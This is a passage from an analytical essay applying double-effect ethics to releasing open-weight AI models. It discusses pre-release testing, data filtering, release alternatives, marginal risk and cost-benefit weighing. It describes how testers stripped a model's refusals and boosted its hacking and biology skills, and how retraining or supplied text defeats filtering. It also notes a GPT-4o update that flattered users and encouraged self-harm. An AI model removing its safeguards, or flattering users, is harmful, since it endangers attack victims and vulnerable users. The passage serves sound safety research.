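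Records of attacks also arrive late. On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency's officials dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. A laboratory that decided in October from recorded attacks alone could have missed an increase that had already begun.

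## What must a developer do before release to count as diligent?

Tests and attack records give a developer incomplete evidence of a model's dangers, but the developer decides how hard to look for them and what to do about those it finds. Writers on double effect offer two starting points for judging how much effort the developer owes.

Connell writes in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The political philosopher Michael Walzer asked for more in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), because he thought soldiers could too easily excuse civilian deaths by saying they hadn't intended them. He argued that soldiers must also try to reduce those deaths and accept risks to themselves in doing so.

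One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Soldiers clearing a village threw bombs into the cellars before going in, and civilians were sheltering in some of them. Shouting a warning first gave civilians a chance to answer, but any German soldiers inside might come out shooting. Walzer thought the soldiers were right to shout. He set the limit on the risk they should accept roughly where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

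Under these requirements, a developer has four duties before release. It has to investigate what harm its model could do, because otherwise it can't look for a less harmful route. It also has to reduce the harm it finds, compare other ways of providing the same benefits, and bear some of the burden itself. That burden is lost money, time and customers, so a developer has less excuse than a soldier for refusing it. Fulfilling these duties doesn't guarantee permission to publish, since a careful investigation may show that the model is too dangerous.

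### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is one of the most detailed public examples of such an investigation. Wallace and colleagues began by criticizing developers' usual practice of reporting how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, so its original refusal rate is a poor guide to how the retrained version will behave.

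The team therefore simulated an attack, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it sets of problems, including laboratory instructions with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 challenges from security competitions.

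OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. The hacking training had very little effect. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

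Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but wouldn't substantially advance those capabilities. OpenAI published the model partly because of these results.

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because the team had maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This understated what the other models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. A more serious problem is that the "worst case" reflects only what one capable team achieved, and may understate what gpt-oss could do. They admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try putting back the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

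Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. OpenAI's study had assumed that people would remove the safeguards, so these versions don't show that it failed. Their better objection is that OpenAI judged its own model, by its own rules, without external oversight. SecureBio helped with the tests and other outsiders commented, but OpenAI still made the decision. OpenAI did, however, delay the release for extra testing and publish what it found. Özcan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

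OpenAI's results are now out of date because open-weight models have become much better at hacking. A laboratory can use the same method, but it needs to produce its own results.

The method has also become more demanding. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary test before an open release. It calls for auditors to have full access to the weights and for developers to test other kinds of tampering, such as merging the model with another. It also recommends new tests after any material change to the training, the tools or how the developer plans to release the model.

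Developers have good reason to test against a strong attacker even if most users have little skill. A professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result for anyone to download. The coding laboratory therefore can't assume that its least skilled users will have access only to the version it published.

The developer has to keep the model produced by this kind of testing secure, because it is more dangerous than the one under review. OpenAI didn't publish the altered weights and described its training methods only in outline.

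### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer that finds a dangerous ability should try to reduce it in a way that lasts after release. One option is to remove the relevant material from the training data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model was trained on the full collection of text and others on filtered versions. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. In some versions, a second program checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main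 training stage, many of them harmless.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and in one form of the test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after their original training. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid those added safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

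An attacker could still afford to train for more than 10,000 steps. Those steps took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and a few thousand more would have cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on may be harder. The research collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering is therefore best seen as a way to make misuse more expensive.

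Data filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the information directly. The filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics and helped with this problem. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The experiments tested factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, in models that had not been trained as assistants. A larger model that can search the web and plan a project might behave differently.

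OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved, and found no clear difference in biology performance. To show diligence, a developer therefore has to measure whether its filter worked, not just report that it filtered its data.

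In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) try to explain filtering's mixed record. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to cyber defence.

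The coding laboratory has this problem. Moonshot's cuts to its training data made its model a little worse at exploiting software flaws. The laboratory could expect a similar cut to help somewhat, but it would still be releasing a capable hacking tool.

Other methods are less ready. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to train selected abilities into separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the published weights, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Methods for making a finished model forget something are weak, and attackers have broken some of the best by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits to study, among other questions, whether further training could improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving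 its offensive ones. The coding laboratory could fund or join that research, but it can't yet rely on such training to work.

Some safeguards are worth including even though users can remove them. For instance, a developer can publish a separate program that screens requests and answers. An intruder will switch it off, but a small company may keep it, and it could prevent accidents there.

### Other ways to provide the benefits

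Connell's instruction also requires a developer to ask whether it could provide the benefits without publishing the full model now. The five main alternatives preserve different benefits.

| Alternative | Benefits it keeps | Benefits it loses or postpones | Control the developer retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | People can use the full model without buying powerful computers | Private hosting, a permanent copy and research on the weights | It can monitor use, block users and withdraw the model |
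| Vetted access | Approved defenders and researchers can study the model, and adapt it if they receive the weights | Access for everyone else, including small firms with no connections | It chooses the recipients, but can't recall a leaked copy |
| Staged release | Everyone eventually gets every benefit of openness | Most users wait | It can stop at any stage before publication |
| Smaller model | Anyone can own, adapt and privately run a weaker model | The full model's performance | None over the published weights, but it keeps the stronger model |
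| Delay | Everyone eventually gets every benefit of openness | Everyone waits | It keeps full control until release |

The best choice depends on which benefits the developer wants to provide. The coding laboratory wants security teams to have its model. Vetted access would give them most of what they need, but hosted access might not. For Hugging Face's security team, a hosted version with fewer refusals would have solved the problem of refusals, but the attack data would still have gone to another company.

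Small companies that want to run the model on their own machines need the weights. The laboratory might publish a smaller model for them and offer the stronger one through its service. That would suit a company writing payroll software better than one whose programs are too complicated for the smaller model. Small size also doesn't guarantee safety. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" threshold if progress continues.

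Connell's wording is decisive only when an alternative provides all of the good. If the alternative provides most of the good and avoids most of the harm, the laboratory has to weigh the extra benefit of releasing the weights against the additional misuse. The laboratory should also describe the benefits specifically. If it gives its aim as "openness", it rules out every hosted model without comparing the benefits and harms. Someone who values owning a model for its own sake would object if ownership were left out, so the laboratory should list it as one benefit among several and ask how many users need it.

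Z.ai combined several of these options in August. Tse and colleagues report that security partners chosen by the company first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, offered the model through its service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes partly from Z.ai's staff, so it is better evidence of the procedure than of how well the tests were done.

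Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes that, as a general rule for such choices, developers take the most open option that the evidence supports and help society prepare for more openness. This gives developers a reason to gather evidence, since they need it to justify more openness. But the rule assumes that openness is the goal, whereas Connell's instruction starts from avoiding harm. In an unclear case, a developer following Connell would look for the least harmful choice that still did the job, rather than the most open choice with enough evidence to support it.

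### Why most of the work comes before release

A developer that runs its own model can correct mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

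Suppose the coding model has a dangerous ability that its developers missed, and it leads to ten break-ins a month. If the laboratory runs the model on its own service and fixes the problem after two months, there will have been 20 break-ins. If it publishes the weights and people use them for two years, there will be 240. A test that catches the problem before release therefore prevents twelve times as many break-ins when the weights are published. The laboratory should be willing to spend much more on testing before it publishes weights than before it launches an ordinary service.

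After release, a developer can still ask hosting websites to take down copies altered for criminal use. If it also runs the model as a service, it can study how people abuse that service and infer what others are probably doing with their own copies. Tse and colleagues add that developers can hide identifying marks in the weights to help investigators trace an altered model to its source, though a determined person can remove them.

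Continued testing is probably the most useful of these measures for the coding laboratory. When a better attack framework appears, staff can connect the published model to it, see what the model can now do, and warn the makers of vulnerable software. Uniacke argues that someone who supplies the means of harm has a stricter duty than a bystander to limit it, which supports paying for this work. The warnings will come too late for some victims, so a promise to issue them can't replace testing before release.

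### What Mistral and Amazon disclosed

The French company Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The public could use the model only through Mistral's service, while security companies, other vetted partners and state authorities were testing a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. This was sensible, because a less restricted version is closer to what an attacker would create from the weights.

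However, Mistral had already announced that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. It could have delayed the release if the testers had found something alarming, but a public promise makes that harder. A staged release is much more convincing when the developer says beforehand what result would make it wait.

The company published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral reports that with the extra training, the model's score on a test of work in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%. Under Tse and colleagues' standard, a change of that size calls for new tests, since a finding about the October preview might not apply to the stronger model that people could download.

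Mistral did measure refusals again. The final version refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, slightly more than the preview and the highest rate Mistral found among open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 51% in the same test. These figures are useful for assessing people who use the model unmodified, but Wallace and colleagues found such figures inadequate for open weights. They had reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero without much difficulty. A reviewer would want to know what Mistral Large 4 could do after someone had reduced its refusals in the same way.

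When Amazon introduced Ergo on 1 December, it gave detailed results for programming, scientific computing and office work, as well as speed and price. Ergo came first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests Amazon reported. These results help customers choose a model. They also give a reviewer a reason to ask about hacking, because coding and hacking skills overlap. To find out, the reviewer would need tests of how well altered copies of the model can carry out attacks.

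Amazon published Ergo under a licence of its own. Licences can forbid misuse, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that developers can enforce such terms. They cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence prohibited. A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it gives little protection against an anonymous intruder.

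### How much cost to accept

Walzer's limit suggests that a developer needn't take precautions so demanding that it can never release anything, but does have to take those that leave the project possible. Filtering that uses less than 1% of the training budget is well within that limit, at least where it works. A delay of a few weeks is too, unless the model will be useless by then.

A large company can afford to test a model with malicious fine-tuning on OpenAI's scale, but a university group may not be able to. Tse and colleagues would ask for lighter checks on models much less capable than the best closed ones, which would help most small developers. A small group with a very capable model doesn't get the same allowance, because its lack of money would not reduce the harm to victims. It could ask a government institute or a larger company to run the tests, and if nobody will, it can offer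 hosted access instead of releasing the weights.

A precaution can count as diligent even if it also benefits the developer. Mistral's three extra weeks gave outside testers more time, which was just as valuable even though the delay also improved the product. But outsiders can better judge a developer's commitment by what it gave up, as when Moonshot accepted a lower score on a skill that many of its legitimate customers want. A developer whose precautions were all free or good for sales hasn't yet shown that it would put safety ahead of its commercial interests when they conflict.

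No set of tests can prove a model safe, so testing could go on forever. A developer can reasonably stop when further tests it could afford are unlikely to change its decision about release. It should explain why it thinks it has reached that point, in enough detail for an outsider to dispute the reasoning.

### Evidence the coding laboratory could show

A reviewer who wanted to know whether the coding laboratory had been diligent could ask for the following:

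- A description of the attackers it had in mind, from a beginner working alone to a criminal group with a million dollars to spend, and what each would want from the model.
- Results from copies that testers had deliberately altered by removing the refusals, adding hacking practice and connecting the best public attack frameworks. The laboratory should state how much time and computing the testers had, and include the attacks that failed.
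- Proof that the results apply to the exact version it plans to publish, with new tests if it trained the model further.
- An account of what it removed from the training data, with scores for attack, defence and ordinary programming before and after, and an estimate of how much retraining would restore the lost skills.
- A comparison of full release with hosted access, vetted access, staged release, a smaller model and delay, naming the users who would lose out under each.
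- Reports from security teams that had the model early, including the flaws they found and whether the makers of the affected software had time to fix them.
- A record, written before testing began, of the results that would make it postpone or cancel the release.
- The opinion of an outside reviewer with full access to the weights, published even if the reviewer disagreed with the decision.
- A list of the costs it accepted, such as lost weeks, lost performance and money spent on tests.
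- A budget and named staff for retesting the model after release, answering reports of misuse and warning people at risk.

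## How would a developer judge whether the benefits are proportionate to the misuse?

Even after careful testing, the coding laboratory would expect its published model to help with some break-ins. The proportionality condition requires a serious enough reason to allow them. Nearly all general-purpose models meet the conditions on the act, the intention and the means to the good, so most release decisions will depend on proportionality.

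### Five questions about the harm

The old manuals of Catholic moral theology were more specific about how weighty the reason must be. Cataldo reports that the manuals generally gave five standards for judging this, and cites John McHugh and Charles Callan's *Moral Theology* (1958) as an example. Cataldo writes about health care, so the right-hand column of this table applies the standards to model weights by analogy.

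| Standard | Question about a release |
|---|---|
| How bad the effect is | How much would each victim lose, how many victims would there be, and could they recover? |
| How far the effect depends on the act | How much of the misuse would happen anyway if the developer kept the weights private? |
| How close the effect is to the act | How much work, and how many decisions by other people, stand between a download and the harm? |
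| How certain the effect is | Is the misuse practically certain, probable or only possible? |
| How strong the duty to prevent the effect is | Does the developer owe these victims more than a bystander would, for example because it supplied the means or promised to protect them? |

The answers can support different conclusions. Some break-ins are practically certain, but many would happen anyway because intruders already have comparable models. An epidemic would be far worse, but it is much less likely to come from a coding model. Cataldo gives no formula for combining the answers.

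The developer can use three of the five standards to calculate the expected additional harm, by multiplying how bad a harm would be by its probability and by the share that depends on the release. The other two, closeness and the duty to prevent harm, don't fit into that calculation because they describe the developer's relation to the harm, not its size. They affect how far the benefits must exceed the harm. None of the five standards measures the benefits, so the developer has to estimate those separately.

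### How proportionality differs from expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (Douglas, 2013) describes how to use it for decisions about dual-use research. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, combines them into possible states of the world, gives each state a value and a probability, and chooses the option with the highest expected value.

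In his example, a scientist could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air. The knowledge has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected result is 2,500 lives saved and 5,000 lost, so under the procedure, the scientist should drop the project. That recommendation would change if the chance of an attack were below 2.5%.

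Uniacke warns against treating the proportionality condition as this kind of calculation, since the condition isn't a way to find the best option. It also limits which benefits can justify a given harm. In her example, a driver whose brakes have failed may swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid hitting several people, but not to avoid hitting a dog or damaging property. Someone who only compared total values could justify hitting the pedestrian if the property was expensive enough.

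Another of Douglas's examples compares the two approaches when the expected benefits and harms are equal. A scientist has a finding with an even chance of a good use, worth +100, and a separate even chance of a bad use, worth −100. Publishing it has a 25% chance of ending at +100, a 25% chance of ending at −100, and a 50% chance of ending at zero because both uses happen or neither does. The expected value is zero, and withholding gives zero for certain, so on expected value both choices are right. A person who thinks we should avoid risk would withhold because of the 25% chance of a bad result. A follower of double effect would probably also withhold, because causing harm needs a weighty justification and an expected gain of zero isn't one, while keeping a finding private normally needs no justification.

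Douglas considers six objections, including risk aversion, but doesn't decide whether they succeed. Two others are that there may be no common scale for everything that matters, such as programmers' time and stolen medical records, and that the probabilities may be little better than guesses. Douglas's answer is to calculate with the best measure available, treat the result as an imperfect indicator, and sometimes override it.

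The people weighing the benefits against the misuse may also be biased, and the work takes time, money and expertise. A simple rule or an expert committee might therefore lead to better choices than asking every scientist to do the calculation. If people tend to underestimate the chance of disaster, they could compensate by giving the worst outcomes extra weight.

Douglas's last objection is that expected value ignores the agent's relation to the harm. Many philosophers would give less weight to harm that the scientist doesn't intend, merely allows, or brings about only through another person's wrongdoing. Douglas suggests that anyone who accepts this could adjust the weights in the sum. A developer using the four conditions should avoid counting the same fact twice. The release already passed the test of intention because the laboratory didn't intend the break-ins, so the laboratory shouldn't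 also discount them for that reason. It can count the intruder's free choice once, when it considers how close the harm is to the release.

### Marginal risk

How much the harm depends on the act corresponds closely to the modern idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess it. The analyst first describes the threat and who would carry it out, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

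They applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of the studies incomplete. In two assessments of their own, they found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because people could adapt the models to depict a particular person and then share the adapted version with others who had no technical skill. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had managed to use open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

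The judgment about software flaws is now out of date, because attackers have begun using open-weight models to find and exploit them. But the method is still in use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats heightened marginal risk as one sign that a danger belongs in a company's safety framework. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models to assess its marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

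Williams and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they doubt the argument that a company can relax its precautions once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model. Misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. A criminal who has heard only of the coding laboratory's model might never find the obscure alternative. Models also have different strengths, so an intruder might do more damage with two than with either alone.

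They also compare the argument to an asbestos case. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without exposure there, but some courts would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect the worker. Ten laboratories that publish similar models could all make the same excuse. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that because there are only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the total risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is hardly negligible if the total is catastrophic.

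Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't determine whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the marginal benefits against the marginal risk and doesn't consider what people lose if the developer withholds the weights. A developer who wants to use it to judge proportionality has to add both steps.

### When small increases add up

Suppose laboratories release ten models in succession, and each release raises the existing risk by 5%. Together, the ten releases raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though every laboratory could describe its own contribution as small. Later releases also add more risk than earlier ones, because each 5% applies to a larger total. The tenth adds nearly 8% of the original risk.

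A laboratory's estimate of how much risk its model adds depends on the baseline it uses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from a moving one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If ten laboratories in turn each release a model that raises risk by 5% over the previous one, all ten report 5% against the moving baseline, but the tenth reports 63% against the fixed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this cumulative effect. A review of published safety policies found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

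Either baseline alone is a misleading test of proportionality. The fixed baseline requires the tenth laboratory to justify nine releases that it didn't make and can't undo, while under the moving one nobody has to justify the total. A laboratory could report both figures, using the moving baseline to measure the harm its own release adds and the fixed one to judge whether the total is too high. If governments or the industry had capped the total increase at 25%, the fifth release would have exceeded the cap by bringing the total to about 28%, and its developer couldn't have used the fact that it added only 5% as an excuse.

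The risk can also fall as society's defences improve. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their thresholds, so a model that was once unacceptable to release can become acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. The coding laboratory might find that a model it would have withheld in October is safe enough to release after software makers have repaired the flaws the model could exploit.

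### Estimating deaths from a pandemic

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* attempts this weighing for biological weapons. It estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with such weapons would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. It puts deaths from COVID at about 30 million, so the estimate implies somewhat more than 30,000 additional expected deaths a year.

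The essay's headline figure is about 100,000 deaths a year. If a pandemic kills 30 million people, reaching that figure would require the annual chance of a pandemic to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or by less if there is also some chance of something worse than COVID. The essay treats harm as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the expected total. One well-publicised attack might also inspire others.

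The estimate compares a world with such open models to one where nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards. It depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to start an epidemic, a number the writer is very unsure about. One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging methods, and the writer replied that a few competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low. Another reader thought 0.1% was too small. The estimate also assumes that companies selling synthetic DNA will keep screening orders poorly. Much better screening could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and keeping virology data out of training might cut it by half or two-thirds.

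The writer values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, open weights would have to make the economy about 0.1% to 1% larger than it would be if people could use the same models only through their developers. The writer doubts they would, but still favours publishing, expecting open weights to help keep AI systems under human control. The writer puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Even so, the writer wouldn't campaign for such releases, and advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against them.

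This conclusion depends on a very small change in a very large number. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. Open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths if they reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. But if they increased it by the same fraction, they would double the harm, and nobody can measure an effect that small. One reader of the essay suggested that open weights could increase existential risk by giving more states and groups access to nearly the best AI. Another found little sign that safety researchers were using the largest open models rather than small ones.

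The manuals apply the standard of certainty only to the bad effect, but a fair reviewer would also apply it to the good effect. A developer who dismissed the pandemic as speculation couldn't then rely on an even more speculative benefit. The estimate covers all models at that level of ability, so a single laboratory can't treat it as the harm from its own release. Today's open-weight models are well ahead of the closed model that prompted the essay, and some of the danger the essay describes may already exist whatever one more laboratory does.

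### What open weights are worth

The best evidence on benefits is about price. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and handles just under 1% of the market. From May to September 2025, open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens and closed ones $1.86, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* On standard tests, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones and usually caught up within 13 weeks.

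Yet closed models handled about 80% of the traffic. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where a user had paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on those tests. They estimated that switching in these cases across the whole market would save $24.8 billion a year. That figure measures savings that users had not made, though an advocate of open weights could quote it as the value of open models. Nagle and Yue estimated a loss of only $350 million to $1.23 billion if people already using open models had to switch to closed ones.

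The $24.8 billion figure doesn't include the cost of switching, which can be high for a company that has built its software around one model. Neither figure includes the value of adapting open models or of what other developers learn from them. Nagle and Yue think this value could be larger than the savings they measured.

People have also begun using open models much more. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from four leading American laboratories fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Traffic to those models grew nearly fortyfold, but total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. The remaining 77% includes some closed models from other companies, and OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models. Still, users have probably now made a good part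 of the savings that Nagle and Yue found they were missing.

In Taboga's paper, one developer estimates that an hour of assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Not every open model is that cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost 35% less than Claude Opus 4.8 to run through a standard set of tests, but more than three times as much as the open-weight GLM-5.2.

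The benefits to research are harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer has retired it. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages that commercial developers neglect. Casper and colleagues note that the spread and effects of open-weight models are difficult to track, so both the benefits and the harms are hard to count.

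The coding laboratory can't claim all of this value for one release. If it counts only the break-ins its model adds to those already possible with other models, it must also count only the benefits its model adds. A programmer who could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro gains only the difference between the two models.

### Who gains and who is harmed

If a company stops paying for a closed model and switches to an open-weight one, part of what it saves is profit that the closed model's developer loses. Taboga argues that open weights mostly move profits around the industry, often towards firms that own computing infrastructure, distribution or customer relationships. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, shares in two rival Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% within days, although other news affected the markets too. A developer that counts its users' savings without allowing for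 such transfers will overstate the good it does.

Developers themselves may gain more from openness in the long term than immediately. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate from data on published models that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and that developers accept those costs because of longer-term considerations.

Users with computers and technical staff gain most directly. Taboga observes that most customers can't turn weights into a working service, so they buy a finished product from someone else. A small clinic might benefit eventually if its software supplier uses the coding model. Meanwhile, the clinic is an easy target because it has old computers and nobody to update them. After an intrusion, its patients, most of whom will never have heard of the model, could lose their privacy or miss treatment.

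An expected-value calculation leaves out this difference unless someone adds it. If a million programmers each save $50, the total is $50 million, which on the essay's lower valuation would balance 50 deaths. Uniacke's rule about the pedestrian suggests that convenience can't justify those deaths, however many people enjoy it. As a general rule, that is too strict, because it would forbid building roads, on which some people will certainly die so that many others can travel faster. But most people who bear the risks of the roads also use them, and they have some say over speed limits. The clinic's patients have much less say over a laboratory's release, so the laboratory would need a stronger reason than a road builder whose project had the same total benefits and deaths. The laboratory could also distribute the benefits and risks more evenly, for example by paying for security work at clinics.

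### The coding laboratory does the sum

The coding laboratory is comparing publishing the model's weights with offering the model only through its own service. All the figures are invented and cover the first year after release.

| Effect of publishing | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit to companies that want their own copy | 5,000 companies × $7,000 | $35 million |
| Break-ins that security teams could not otherwise have stopped | 150 × $100,000 | $15 million |
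| Additional break-ins | 200 × $100,000 | $20 million |

Each company gets $35,000 worth of work from the model, but the laboratory counts only $7,000 because the company could have got the other $28,000 from the hosted service or another open-weight model. Intruders use the published model in 1,000 break-ins. The laboratory believes 800 of these would have happened anyway with other tools, which leaves 200. The 150 break-ins that security teams stop are all ones that intruders would have attempted even without the release.

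Before starting, the laboratory decided that the benefits must be at least twice the expected harm, because the victims haven't agreed to the risk and nobody can recall the weights. The additional break-ins cost $20 million, so the benefits must reach $40 million. They come to $50 million, and the release passes this test.

The result depends most on the assumption that 800 of the break-ins would have happened anyway. If the true number is 700, there are 300 additional break-ins costing $30 million. The benefits would then have to reach $60 million, and the release fails. The verdict changes at 750, which lowers the share from 80% to 75%. By comparison, the benefits would have to fall by a fifth to change the verdict, and the average loss from a break-in would have to rise by 40%, because a higher loss also raises the benefit of each attack that security teams stop. The laboratory also knows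 least about the share of break-ins that would have happened anyway, since nobody has good evidence of how many beginners a new model enables to break in.

If other models were poorer substitutes for everyone, the companies would also depend more on the release. Suppose both groups could get only 70% of what they wanted elsewhere. The companies' benefit would rise to $52.5 million and the total to $67.5 million, enough to justify the $30 million of harm. The release fails only if intruders depend on it sufficiently more than honest users do. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence about both groups, and should be suspicious of a developer that accounts for substitutes when estimating harm but not when estimating benefits. If the laboratory had counted the full $35,000 for each company, the release would have passed even with 950 additional break-ins.

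The sum also leaves out deaths, stolen medical records and rare disasters. Suppose an intruder might use the model to shut down hospitals across a region, at a cost of $2 billion. With benefits of $50 million and a required ratio of two to one, the laboratory can accept $25 million of expected harm, and ordinary break-ins already account for $20 million. A one-in-400 chance of the disaster would use up the remaining $5 million. The laboratory can't tell a one-in-400 chance from a one-in-4,000 chance, so before relying on the rest of the calculation, it would need good evidence that the model couldn't help anyone do that kind of damage.

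## How do the release rules now in use compare with the four conditions?

Current release rules serve some of the same purposes as double effect, although developers and governments didn't write them with it in mind. The policy summary that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 is the best one to examine closely, because it treats open weights as a separate decision. In it, DeepSeek carefully considers how much harm a release might do, but says very little about what the company aims to achieve or how the benefits come about, and sets no minimum for the benefits.

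### DeepSeek's policy

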